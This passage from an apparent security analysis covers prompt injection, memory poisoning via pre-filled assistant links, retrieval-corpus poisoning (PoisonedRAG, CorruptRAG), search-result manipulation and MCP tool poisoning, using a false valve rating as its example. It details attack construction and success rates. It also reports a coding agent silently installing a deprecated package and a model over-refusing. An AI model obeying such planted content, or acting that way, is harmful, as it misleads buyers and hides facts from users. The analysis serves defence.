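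Instructions at the end of the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for those in the document, possibly because text near the end has more influence on what the model writes next. Supplier B can write only in the document, so the lower rate better matches its situation.

The study probably overstates the risk from current models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and three of the other four models are small open ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The test documents were also artificial. Each of the five models generated one per task from a template, and the researchers reviewed and edited them by hand. They measured success by searching the output for text that suggested the attack had worked, so they could have counted a report as a success even if it mentioned a false value only to reject it. But this crude check does not obviously explain why the same model resisted every override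 and accepted nearly half of the falsifications.

### Notes that stay in memory

An injected instruction normally affects one answer, but its effect can last for months if it makes the system save a note. Such notes usually hold users' preferences, details of past projects and explicit instructions. According to Microsoft, an assistant treats a planted note as a legitimate user preference. The note is separate from the page or link that produced it, so later conversations may not show that an outsider wrote it.

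In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were already trying to use prompt injection for advertising. Over 60 days, they examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts intended to influence an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and software. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor.

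The companies put the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" or similar sharing links. Most major assistants accept a web address that already contains a request, so when a person clicks the button, the assistant opens with the company's text in place of anything the person would have typed. The text contains a request for the summary the person wanted, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. In the most aggressive examples, the memory instruction includes whole passages of marketing copy.

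Such a link falls between direct and indirect injection. The company writes the order, but it arrives in the place reserved for the user's request. Training a model to rank users above documents therefore helps little, because the order appears to come from the user.

Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that generate these buttons, including a ready-made software package called CiteMET. Promoters advertise the tools as a way to make AI assistants cite a website more often. A marketing department can therefore use the method without knowing much about language models, and may not think of it as an attack.

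Microsoft counted attempts but gave no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or how many recommendations changed. It said that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that researchers could no longer reproduce some behaviours reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. The study covered only links in email, so it would have missed buttons on web pages unless someone had emailed the same links. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, overstated the findings. It turned 50 prompts from 31 companies into "over 50 companies" and classified the attempts as harm that had already happened.

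In the valve example, the buyer might read an article about choosing valves on supplier B's website and click a button to summarise it. The button opens the purchasing system with a request already filled in. The buyer gets a useful summary, and the system saves a note that supplier B is an authoritative source on valve ratings.

Six weeks later, the buyer asks for a valve for the 300-bar line, and the software adds the saved note to the context. The documents agent finds the genuine certificate for 250 bar, while the web agent finds a claim of 400 bar on supplier B's website. The writing agent might otherwise prefer the certificate or report the conflict, but the note gives it a reason to use the website's figure. Scanning that day's documents and web pages for hidden instructions would find nothing, because the only instruction arrived six weeks earlier, with a click the buyer has probably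 forgotten.

This attack works only if the purchasing system accepts requests through links and lets a request write to memory. The operator can check both conditions. Microsoft advises users to review and delete saved notes, and it advises security teams to search email and chat logs for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This search can identify people who may have clicked such a link, but it misses links with different wording. Deleting a link also does not remove a note already saved by the system.

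### Fourteen routes through a six-agent system

Dividing work among several agents gives attackers more places to inject instructions. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested 14 routes into a six-agent system that analysed financial documents. One agent coordinated the work, and the others retrieved filings, ran calculations, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. The agents' system prompts told them to reject unauthorised requests.

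The researchers made 50 attempts by each route. They began with attacks written by hand, produced variations from templates, and revised the ones that failed in early rounds. They then tried four defences together:

- **Signed messages.** Each message between agents carries a cryptographic signature and a record of where it came from, and the receiving agent sets aside anything unsigned.
- **Checks between agents.** Software checks each message's structure and length, and a small classifier looks for instructions in text that should contain only data.
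- **Limited tools.** Each agent can use only the tools that its role requires, whatever its prompt or context says.
- **Monitoring.** A separate agent looks for unusual patterns of communication, such as a message to an unexpected recipient.

| Where the injection enters | Routes | System prompts only | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs, including retrieved documents | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
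| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| Coordinating agent's decisions | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |
| All routes, as published | 14 | 31.2% | 4.2% |

Injection through retrieved documents succeeded 48% of the time, the highest rate for any single route. Instructions in tool descriptions succeeded 42% of the time. Messages between agents matter because they bypass filters at the edge of a system, and some injected prompts can copy themselves from one agent to the next.

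Each defence helped mainly against the attacks it was designed for. Signing alone cut the success rate of attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8% but made no difference to attacks through tool outputs. The checks between agents cut the success rate of tool-output attacks from 43% to 9.5%. Limiting tools stopped every observed attempt to gain extra privileges, and monitoring cut the success rate of attacks on the coordinating agent's decisions from 28% to 4.5%. The combined defences added about 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds, and the classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content.

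The published total of 4.2% does not match the rates for the four groups. Weighting each group by its number of routes gives (3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14, or 3.2%. The same calculation reproduces the 31.2% total without defences, so at least one of the figures with defences is probably wrong, although the reduction is large either way.

These rates are a poor estimate for a system built today. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. For each route, Paul and Nandy reported the highest rate among the three, so it is possible that no single model failed 43% of the time. They also warn that attackers who adapt to the defences may succeed more often than the fixed set of attacks they tested.

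For misinformation, the definition of success is a bigger problem. Paul and Nandy counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope. Corrupting the output passed to another agent was among the attacker's goals, but the results don't separate it from stealing data or skipping a compliance check. A documents agent that reports 400 bar is using only its permitted tools and sending a normal message to its usual recipient, with a signature that correctly identifies the sender. The fall from 31.2% to 4.2% is therefore good evidence that these defences restrain agents' actions, but much weaker evidence that they keep false figures out of a report.

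### How often current models comply

Newer models follow planted instructions much less often than models from 2024 did, at least in the best cases. The available figures come from developers testing their own models, from Gray Swan, and from academic benchmarks. They are hard to compare because the testers allowed different numbers of attempts and defined success differently.

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people attacked 13 models. The participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually would not have. The researchers therefore regard the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single turn. The researchers include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the contest.

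Gray Swan also runs a benchmark for indirect injection. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives several models' results on a version with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. In late 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety results, and iAfrica and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported the tracker's injection rates. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Sol.

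The AI company Reflection tested its model Beam and ten other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026). It used one fixed message, in which the attacker posed as the user, and placed it in a tool's output. The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) covers 40 tasks and a wider mix of models, including some old ones.

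| Source | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Harmful action performed, and in most scenarios also concealed in the reply | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) per attempt |
| The Space Lab | Not defined in the article | Claude Opus 5: 0.2% for one attempt, 2.0% within 15; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% within 15 |
| iAfrica and Fakti.bg, on Gray Swan's tracker | Model "compromised" | Within 15 attacks: 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon), 64.7% (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 94.3% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |
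| Gray Swan, November 2026 contest | A "break", which may include attacks other than injection | 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) to 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) per attempt |
| Cross, on OpenAI's figures | Not defined in the article | GPT-6 Sol: 0.01% direct, 2.87% indirect |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Attacker's goal completed | 0% (several models) to 45.4% (Inkling 1T) |
| *INFUSE* | A language model judged the run compromised | 19.6% on average |

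Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A rate of 11.4% per attempt becomes 84% over 15 attempts. At 0.2%, the formula gives about 3%, a little above the 2.0% reported for Claude Opus 5, probably because its failures cluster in a few scenarios. Supplier B can get a new attempt from the same data sheet each time someone looks for a valve, with no further effort. If one of those attempts leaves a note in memory, the others don't need to succeed.

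A model with a low average attack success rate can still be vulnerable in some scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the 2025 contest, but contestants still found a successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. Those attacks were unusually effective on the other models too, working between 44% and 81% of the time.

A test with one fixed attack is less demanding than one that allows repeated attempts. Kimi K3 failed in at most 0.2% of Reflection's trials, while its close relative Kimi K3.1 Pro failed in 64.7% of Gray Swan's cases when attackers had 15 attempts. This comparison is rough because the models and scenarios differ, but Beam's results show a similar pattern. The fixed message succeeded against Beam in 3.1% and 3.6% of trials on two sets of tasks. Gray Swan then attacked Beam with a program that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario, and found at least one working injection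 in most scenarios.

Simple precautions can lower these rates considerably. Reflection added a short policy to the developer's prompt, telling the model to treat tool outputs as data and ignore any instructions in them. On one set of tasks, this cut the success rate against Inkling 1T from 43.4% to 1.1%. On the other set, the rate against GPT-OSS-120B fell less, from 38.6% to 11.6%. The Space Lab reports that attacks in Anthropic's browser test succeeded 3.70% of the time against Claude Opus 5 without extra safeguards, and in none of 129 scenarios when one program checked what the model read and another reviewed risky actions.

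These precautions leave a gap for false claims. Reflection's policy explicitly allows tool outputs to supply values for the user's task, as any useful policy must, and a false pressure rating is such a value. Writing "400 bar" in a report is unlikely to look like a risky action. These rates therefore don't show how often planted text would mislead the valve buyer. The nearest published measurement comes from Watson and colleagues' procurement task, in which instructions to falsify information succeeded 74% of the time across a set of mostly older models.

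## Poisoning the documents an agent retrieves

Supplier B's false data sheet can mislead the documents agent without containing any instruction. But the software first has to retrieve it from among thousands or millions of others, and the model then has to use it over any genuine documents retrieved with it.

### How retrieval picks documents

Before anyone asks a question, a program called an encoder converts each passage in the corpus into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the same encoder or a second one converts it into a vector too.

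The retriever then scores each passage by how similar its vector is to the question's. One common score is the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. If vectors had only two numbers, a data sheet at (2, 1) would score 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 against a question at (2, 1), while a canteen menu at (0, 1) would score 1. Another common score, cosine similarity, divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, so only their directions affect the score.

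The retriever passes the *k* highest-scoring passages to the model, along with the question and the developer's instructions. The developer chooses *k*, and researchers often use 5. With *k* = 5, the model never receives the sixth-ranked passage, however reliable it is, so a false passage can do harm just by pushing a true one out of the top five.

### The two conditions for a poisoned document

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the founding study of this attack. Its attacker chooses a question and the false answer they want the model to give. They can add a few texts to the corpus but cannot read the corpus or query the model.

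They write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let *D* be the original corpus, Γ the set of poisoned texts, and E(*Q*; *D* ∪ Γ) the *k* passages that the retriever fetches for *Q* from the two combined. With *M* target questions, the attacker wants the Γ that maximises

(1/*M*) × Σᵢ 1[ LLM(*Qᵢ*; E(*Qᵢ*; *D* ∪ Γ)) = *Rᵢ* ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the model gives the target answer to question *i* and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate. The attacker's only constraint is the number of texts allowed per question.

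An attacker who can't see the corpus or the model can't solve this directly, so Zou and colleagues derive two conditions from it. The retrieval condition is that the poisoned text must be among the *k* passages in E, since otherwise it can't affect the answer. The generation condition is that the text, once retrieved, must lead the model to *R*. They test the generation condition by giving the model the poisoned text alone, because a text that can't produce the false answer by itself is unlikely to do so alongside four other passages.

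The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but a copy of the question contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each poisoned text from two parts: *S*, which makes the whole text resemble the question, and *I*, a passage of about 30 words that presents the false answer as fact. They used GPT-4 to write *I*, which took about two attempts on average.

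How the attacker writes *S* depends on what they know about the retriever. An attacker who knows nothing about it uses the target question as *S*. An attacker who has a copy of the retriever, perhaps because the operator uses a public one, can search for the *S* that maximises

Sim( f_Q(*Q*), f_T(*S* ⊕ *I*) )

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages, Sim is the similarity score, and ⊕ joins two texts. Zou and colleagues' main search method swaps words until the score stops improving. It tends to leave a string of disconnected words at the start of the passage, which a human reader would notice more easily than a question.

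### Five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages, with 100 target questions for each. They added five poisoned texts per question and set *k* to 5. Without an attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly. An attacker who knew nothing about the retriever got the system to give the false answer 97%, 99% and 91% of the time on the three collections. An attacker with a copy of the retriever did no better, at 97%, 94% and 90%, because the simpler texts made without it already reached the model nearly every time.

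Five poisoned texts make up only 0.00019% of the smallest collection, which has 2,681,468 passages. The attack's success depends on their share of the five passages the model receives, which averaged 96% in this test. The millions of passages on other subjects offer no protection because they would not be retrieved anyway. When Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on 21 million Wikipedia passages, it still succeeded at least 94% of the time.

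They also tested the two parts separately. On Natural Questions, one of the three question sets, the question alone (*S*) reached the model every time but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. The false passage alone made up only 48% of the fetched texts but produced the false answer 69% of the time. On another set, HotpotQA, the false passage alone succeeded every time. So an attacker may not need to add the question. A data sheet that names supplier B, the valve and its certified pressure already looks much like a buyer's question.

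### One, three or five poisoned documents

Suppose the documents agent searches for the pressure supplier B's valve can take and retrieves the five best matches (*k* = 5). Before the attack, these are the certificate (with a similarity of 0.82), the genuine data sheet (0.80), a test report (0.74), a maintenance manual (0.69) and an old purchase order (0.65). The scores in this example are invented. Supplier B then adds data sheets that give 400 bar, and each scores above 0.85.

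One poisoned data sheet displaces only the purchase order from the five retrieved documents. Three also displace the manual and the test report, and five displace everything, leaving the model no evidence that anyone rated the valve at 250 bar. Zou and colleagues measured how often the attack succeeded with different numbers of poisoned texts among the five. The table gives the range across their three question sets for an attacker without a copy of the retriever.

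| Poisoned passages among the five | Genuine passages left in the valve example | Attack success rate measured by Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certificate, data sheet, test report, manual | 44–54% |
| 3 | Certificate, data sheet | 78–84% |
| 5 | None | 99–100% |

In the first row, one false passage against four genuine ones still wins about half the time, probably in part because genuine passages don't always contain the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked the five passages fetched for each of 50 ordinary questions and found that for most questions, fewer than three were relevant. In the valve example, the manual might not mention certified pressure at all. If only the certificate and the genuine data sheet give the figure, the poisoned sheet competes with two passages, and for a less common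 valve it might compete with one. Defences that have the model answer from each passage separately and then take a vote also depend on how many genuine passages contain the answer.

### Making one document enough

Zhang, Chen and colleagues object that planting five texts for every question is laborious and conspicuous. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants only one. As in PoisonedRAG, the text starts with the target question, but the rest also mentions the correct answer, dismisses it as outdated, and presents the false one as the latest information. This is meant to make the model disregard the genuine passages retrieved with it.

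In tests with four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, CorruptRAG succeeded 84% to 98% of the time, compared with 48% to 83% for PoisonedRAG when it was also limited to one poisoned text. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference to CorruptRAG's success rate.

One version of the attack joins these statements together. It works on the target question but can fail on a related one. In the other version, a language model rewrites the statements as a coherent passage, which is meant to affect answers to related questions too. In the valve example, the agent might then give wrong answers to both "What is the certified pressure?" and "Can this valve go in the 300-bar line?"

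CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer, and supplier B knows what its own certificate says. The method also suits engineering documents unusually well, because manufacturers do revise data sheets, and a genuine revision notice, like the attacker's text, gives the old rating and declares it obsolete. A model that ignored such notices would sometimes use obsolete ratings, while a rule to prefer the newest document would help the attacker.

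Screening for instructions doesn't reliably catch poisoned documents. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had a language model inspect texts for signs of attack. It caught 95% of the texts that contained injected instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's. In the CorruptRAG test, it also wrongly flagged 20% of clean texts.

### When a document contradicts what the model learned

In Zou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 gave the planted answer between 92% and 97% of the time across three question sets, although many of the questions were trivia it had very probably learned in training. For example, it named John Williams, the planted answer, as the composer of the *Mission: Impossible* theme instead of Lalo Schifrin. A model's own knowledge might still protect it against some false documents.

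These rates probably exaggerate how easily a document overrides what a model learned in training. The developer's prompt in the experiment told the model to answer from the passages, so it repeated false ones partly because it was following instructions. The rates also include questions the model might not have been able to answer without the passages. The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared in the reply. When they read GPT-4's replies to the Natural Questions set themselves, the rate fell from 97% to 92%. One reply said John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe", a phrase taken from the planted passage, and then named the real composer.

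More recent evidence comes from research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested two open systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each, as well as Google's Gemini Deep Research. The researchers wrote documents supporting conclusions that people had checked and found to be false. Other models consistently classified these documents as misleading, but the research agents could still endorse the false conclusions in their reports. So an agent that is able to recognise a misleading document may not do so during a long task when nobody has asked it to judge the document.

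Ordinary search results can have a similar effect without an attacker. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared one agent's answers to yes-or-no questions with and without Google Search. With search, the agent was usually more inclined to endorse risky medical treatments, often because it had found unreliable sources such as anecdotal blogs.

Newer models vary widely in how vulnerable they are to false pages. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, placed such pages among real search results and checked whether 13 models recommended the attacker's product. The attack's success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates don't directly measure how models handle pages that contradict what they know, since a model may know nothing about an obscure product. But GPT-5.4 mini, for which the rate was 0.8%, ran few searches, and Chen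 and colleagues suggest that GPT models rely more on their training than on what they find.

That kind of resistance wouldn't help the valve buyer much, because the certified pressure has to come from documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a more promising approach, flagging the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answering from the remaining sources. But the model can also be too cautious. In a separate test of add-ons for AI agents, it refused to give a useful answer to any of ten questions, even when nobody had tampered with the search results.

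### The manufacturer's knowledge base

Research on corpus poisoning generally assumes that the attacker can write to the corpus. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) write in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that this assumption is often unrealistic for private or curated collections. It would be unrealistic for the manufacturer too if only its quality department could add documents. But a supplier portal or searchable maintenance tickets would let supplier B and many employees add text to the corpus.

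The attacker also has to anticipate the question, though its exact wording doesn't matter very much. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG both build the exact target question into the text, and a real buyer may word it differently. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, PoisonedRAG still succeeded between 79% and 93% of the time.

An agent is harder to deceive than a system that searches once. Zou and colleagues tested an agent that reasons about a question, decides what to search for, reads the results and may search again. The attack's success rate was between 52% and 72%, compared with more than 90% against the basic system. They don't explain the drop, but the agent writes its own search terms, which may match the poisoned text less closely, and further searches may bring in genuine passages. This range is a better guide to the documents agent than the 90% figure, but it comes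 from older models and would probably be different today.

Genuine documents can dilute the attack if the retriever fetches enough of them. With *k* = 50 and five poisoned texts, only about 10% of the fetched passages were poisoned, but the attack succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA. A larger *k* helps only when the additional passages contain the right answer. If the manufacturer holds one certificate for supplier B's valve, the next 45 passages will mostly be about other valves.

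The operator might not notice the attack in routine testing. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted. Malicious texts written without a copy of the retriever were retrieved for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. A purchasing system could therefore pass a general accuracy test while giving the wrong pressure for one valve. To find the false data sheet by testing, the operator would have to ask the specific questions on which a wrong answer would be dangerous and already know the right answers.

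### Getting a false page into search results

Anyone can publish on the open web, but an attacker can't count on a search engine returning their page. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov cite an estimate that companies spend more than $80 billion a year trying to rank higher in ordinary search.

The researchers' own attack, WARP, avoids this problem by adding text to pages that search engines already return. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, restaurants and cancelling an internet contract, through three open research agents. Of the web addresses the agents retrieved, 17% to 23% were on platforms where users write the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The same pages also came up repeatedly. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions about comparing products. An attacker can find these pages by running likely searches, and then add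 a comment without knowing how a user will word a question.

The researchers simulated the attack by altering intercepted search results, without posting anything false online. They added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the short summary of one page. For the agent Co-STORM, the search returned that page in 60.6% of runs. In those runs, the report mentioned the invented name 50.6% of the time, so the overall success rate was 0.606 × 0.506, or about 31%. A threat model needs both factors, which correspond to the retrieval and generation conditions. The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports in which agents cited the text, but in the body of the paper this range covers only runs in which the search returned the altered page.

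Success also depended on the topic. For supplements, the searches rarely returned the same user-written pages, so an attacker had few pages to target. An invented roadside-assistance company got into at least two-thirds of reports when its page appeared, while an invented cryptocurrency got into 30% at most. The researchers suspect models are more likely to discount unknown cryptocurrencies. All the attack tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

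Commercial products differ in how often they cite user-written platforms, which accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but 0.4% in OpenAI's. The researchers couldn't run the attack on either product without putting false text on the live web.

WARP would probably work poorly for industrial valves, because there may be no popular discussion thread about them. Supplier B has its own website and doesn't need a thread, but a rival would have more trouble.

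### Getting an agent to believe the page

Chen and colleagues assumed that the search engine had already returned the false page. They used 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced either one or three of the top ten results. The table gives average success rates across the 13 models and the highest rate for any single model.

| What the attacker planted | Average | Highest |
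|---|---|---|
| An instruction hidden in a page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| A false statement hidden in the same place | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false summary in the search results, with a neutral page behind it | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages posing as independent sources | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A page posing as an authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

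Hidden instructions barely worked, but false evidence presented openly often did. This fits the prompt-injection results, where models resisted obvious orders better than apparent corrections. Chen and colleagues think this is because safety training teaches models to refuse suspicious instructions, and a page that merely agrees with two other pages contains no such instructions.

In Chen and colleagues' tests with Gemini 3 Flash, the attack success rate rose from 39% with one planted page to 55% with two and 77% with three, when the pages looked like different sources. Repeating the same source did not help, and neither did placing a page higher among the ten results. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* also found that position had limited influence, but it found little difference from adding documents after the first, which seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' result. Its added documents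 may have looked less independent of one another, or long research tasks may work differently from short recommendations.

In the last row of the table, 15% of the answers that did not recommend the attacker's product had still shifted noticeably in its favour. For example, a buyer's report might correctly give the rating as 250 bar but add that supplier B is said to have obtained a higher one.

Cheaper models were often more vulnerable than larger models from the same family. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended the attacker's product in 12.5% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 20.1%, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An operator who runs a web agent on a small model to save money may be using the most vulnerable model to read text that strangers can write.

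Agents that keep searching may recover from a single false page. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes research in which follow-up searches and cross-checking often diluted the effect of one planted page. The attack became much more effective when the attacker could add an entry to every search's results and keep the entries consistent. But the paper also reports that one unreliable page produced a success rate of 90.5% in *SafeSearch*'s worst case, and that hard-to-verify claims were the most dangerous. The gap between that rate and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0% shows that success depends heavily on the model, the agent's software and the claim, so operators can't assume that a rate measured on another system applies to their own.

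These experiments inserted false pages into controlled search results, so they don't measure how often attackers succeed on the live web. Some people appear to be trying. After Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov's work received publicity, several online communities reported that people were posting material to manipulate AI answers, and a forum about medical supplements changed its moderation. The researchers then tested 460 questions based on posts in such forums. Altering one search result made the agent recommend a nonexistent compound in about 10% of its reports. AI systems can also repeat false material that nobody planted to deceive them. Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, apparently because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

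Businesses also have an incentive to poison documents. *Security of Deep Research Agents* describes a 2025 study in which researchers changed the recommendations of AI search systems by putting instructions in web pages. The researchers call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by manipulating the results whether or not its rivals do, but the recommendations become less useful to everyone if they all do it.

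Supplier B could use the most effective method in Chen and colleagues' table with little work. It could publish the 400-bar figure on its website, send it to a distributor for its catalogue, and post a forum comment that links to both. The web agent might then report three sources for 400 bar, while the documents agent has a single certificate for 250 bar.

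## Compromised third-party tools that return false information

The web pages give 400 bar and the certificate gives 250. The rating tool seems well placed to settle this conflict because an outside company runs it, not supplier B. If the tool also returns 400, the buyer has an apparently neutral reason to disregard the certificate.

A tool provider can get false information to the data agent more reliably than someone who plants a web page, because the agent calls the rating tool directly and receives whatever the provider sends.

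### One call to the rating tool

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, both describe how a tool call proceeds under MCP. In the valve system, it would go like this:

1. **Registration.** An administrator adds the rating company's server to the host's configuration file, often by copying a few lines from the company's documentation. The host connects to the server, which returns a name, a plain-language description and a list of inputs for each tool. The host puts these in the model's context.
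2. **Choice.** The buyer asks for a valve, and the model uses the descriptions to decide which tool to call.
3. **Call.** The model writes a request with the supplier's name and the valve's model number, and the host sends it to the server.
4. **Execution.** The server runs its code, which neither the host nor the model can see.
5. **Result.** The server returns an answer. The host adds it to the context, where it can influence everything the model writes afterwards.
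6. **Restart.** The next time the host starts, it usually connects to the same server again without asking anyone to approve it.

A tool's provider can mislead the agent in four ways. It can write a deceptive description for the model to rely on when choosing a tool, or it can return false data. It can change the description or the data after the administrator has approved the tool. It can also tamper with data from other companies' tools if the model passes that data through the provider's tool.

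MCP marketplaces may do little checking before they list a server. OX Security submitted a harmless test server to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it, according to Xakep's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026). In a later study, OX could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code (Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*).

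Sometimes no person chooses the provider. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes coding sessions in which an AI agent installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent had apparently recalled the package's name from its training data. One agent looked up the package, found a deprecation notice, and installed it without telling the user. If the manufacturer's staff used a coding agent to set up the purchasing system, they may not know who provides all its tools.

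### Descriptions that attract or redirect the agent

A model cannot compare a tool's description with its code, so a provider can get its tool called more often just by writing a more attractive description. In *Les Dissonances*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues gave an agent an ordinary Google search tool and a malicious one whose description promised fast responses. The model, Qwen 2.5, chose the malicious tool for all 30 test questions.

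The researchers then automated the rewriting of descriptions. In most of their tests, models chose the rewritten tool more than half the time, although Llama 3.1 often picked whichever tool came first. GPT-4o mini never chose the rewritten tool over two of the search services, perhaps because their original descriptions already had the qualities that models prefer. A dishonest rating service could use this method to draw calls away from an honest one, but only if the valve system has both.

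A tool's description can also contain an instruction to the model, an attack researchers call tool poisoning. The model reads the instruction when the tool is registered and may follow it during a later task that doesn't use the poisoned tool. Wang and colleagues tested this with 353 genuine tools from 45 working MCP servers. In each test, they added one poisoned tool, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which tools it called. They counted the attack as successful only if the model used a genuine tool to carry out the poisoned instruction, such as to read a private key.

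These attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but still less than 3% of the time. The paper gives a total of 1,348 test cases, but its counts for the three attack types add up to 1,497.

The most successful type, at 46.7%, changed one value in the agent's tool call, such as the recipient of an email, without changing which tool the agent chose. This is the closest that Wang and colleagues come to testing misinformation. In the valve system, a poisoned description might contain an instruction to enter 400 whenever the model records a pressure for supplier B. The agent would then call the correct tool when it should, but record a false pressure.

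An instruction that works in a tool's result may fail in the tool's description. Wang and colleagues took instructions from an existing test of tool results and put them in tool descriptions, where they succeeded 0.1% of the time against Qwen3-8B. Instructions the team wrote specifically for descriptions succeeded 41.8% of the time. These specified when to act and gave a plausible reason, while the borrowed ones only stated what to do.

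*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of poisoned tool descriptions. One model drafts a description, a second judges whether it looks malicious, and a third is used to test whether it works. The first model revises the draft for up to three rounds. On 548 MCPTox cases, this method raised the attack success rate against DeepSeek-V3 from 44.8% to 78.4%, but hardly changed the rate against DeepSeek-R1, which was already 66.0%. In the attacker's best case, detection software flagged only 0.3% of the poisoned tools.

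The paper's most prominent result, a rise from 48.2% to 84.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, is less certain. Wang and colleagues had measured between 1.2% and 6.8% for that model on what appear to be the same cases, so the two teams' tests must have differed.

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 types of attack in 2,000 test cases, covering every stage of tool use from the tool's description to its result. It ran real tools, then checked the agent's workspace for effects such as changes to a sensitive file. The average success rate across ten models was 40.35%. The most effective attack, which succeeded 76.5% of the time, used a tool that requested information it didn't need.

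MCPTox and MCP Security Bench both found that more capable models were often easier to attack, and both attribute this to better tool use and instruction following. But GPT-5's results varied widely with the type of attack. It gave a tool unnecessary information in 98.75% of cases, but obeyed only 0.33% of orders in tool results that were made to look as if they came from the user. Watson and colleagues also found that obvious orders worked less well than text that looked like routine work.

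### Why a false result looks normal

Suppose the rating tool should return four fields: the supplier's name, the valve's model number, a certified pressure of 250 and a rating of 4.1 out of 5. A dishonest provider changes 250 to 400 and leaves the other fields alone. The reply doesn't need to contain an instruction, because the buyer has already asked for the pressure and the data agent is set to report it.

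*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes this kind of attack formally. For a tool *f* and an input *x*, a program placed between the agent and the tool first obtains the true result, *o* = *f*(*x*). It then returns a false one,

*õ* = *P*(*f*, *x*, *o*; θ)

Here *P* is the procedure that alters the result, and θ specifies what to alter and how. The false result must keep the original format, report that the call succeeded, stay relevant to the task and be plausible. In the valve example, *o* contains 250, *õ* contains 400, and θ identifies the pressure field and its new value.

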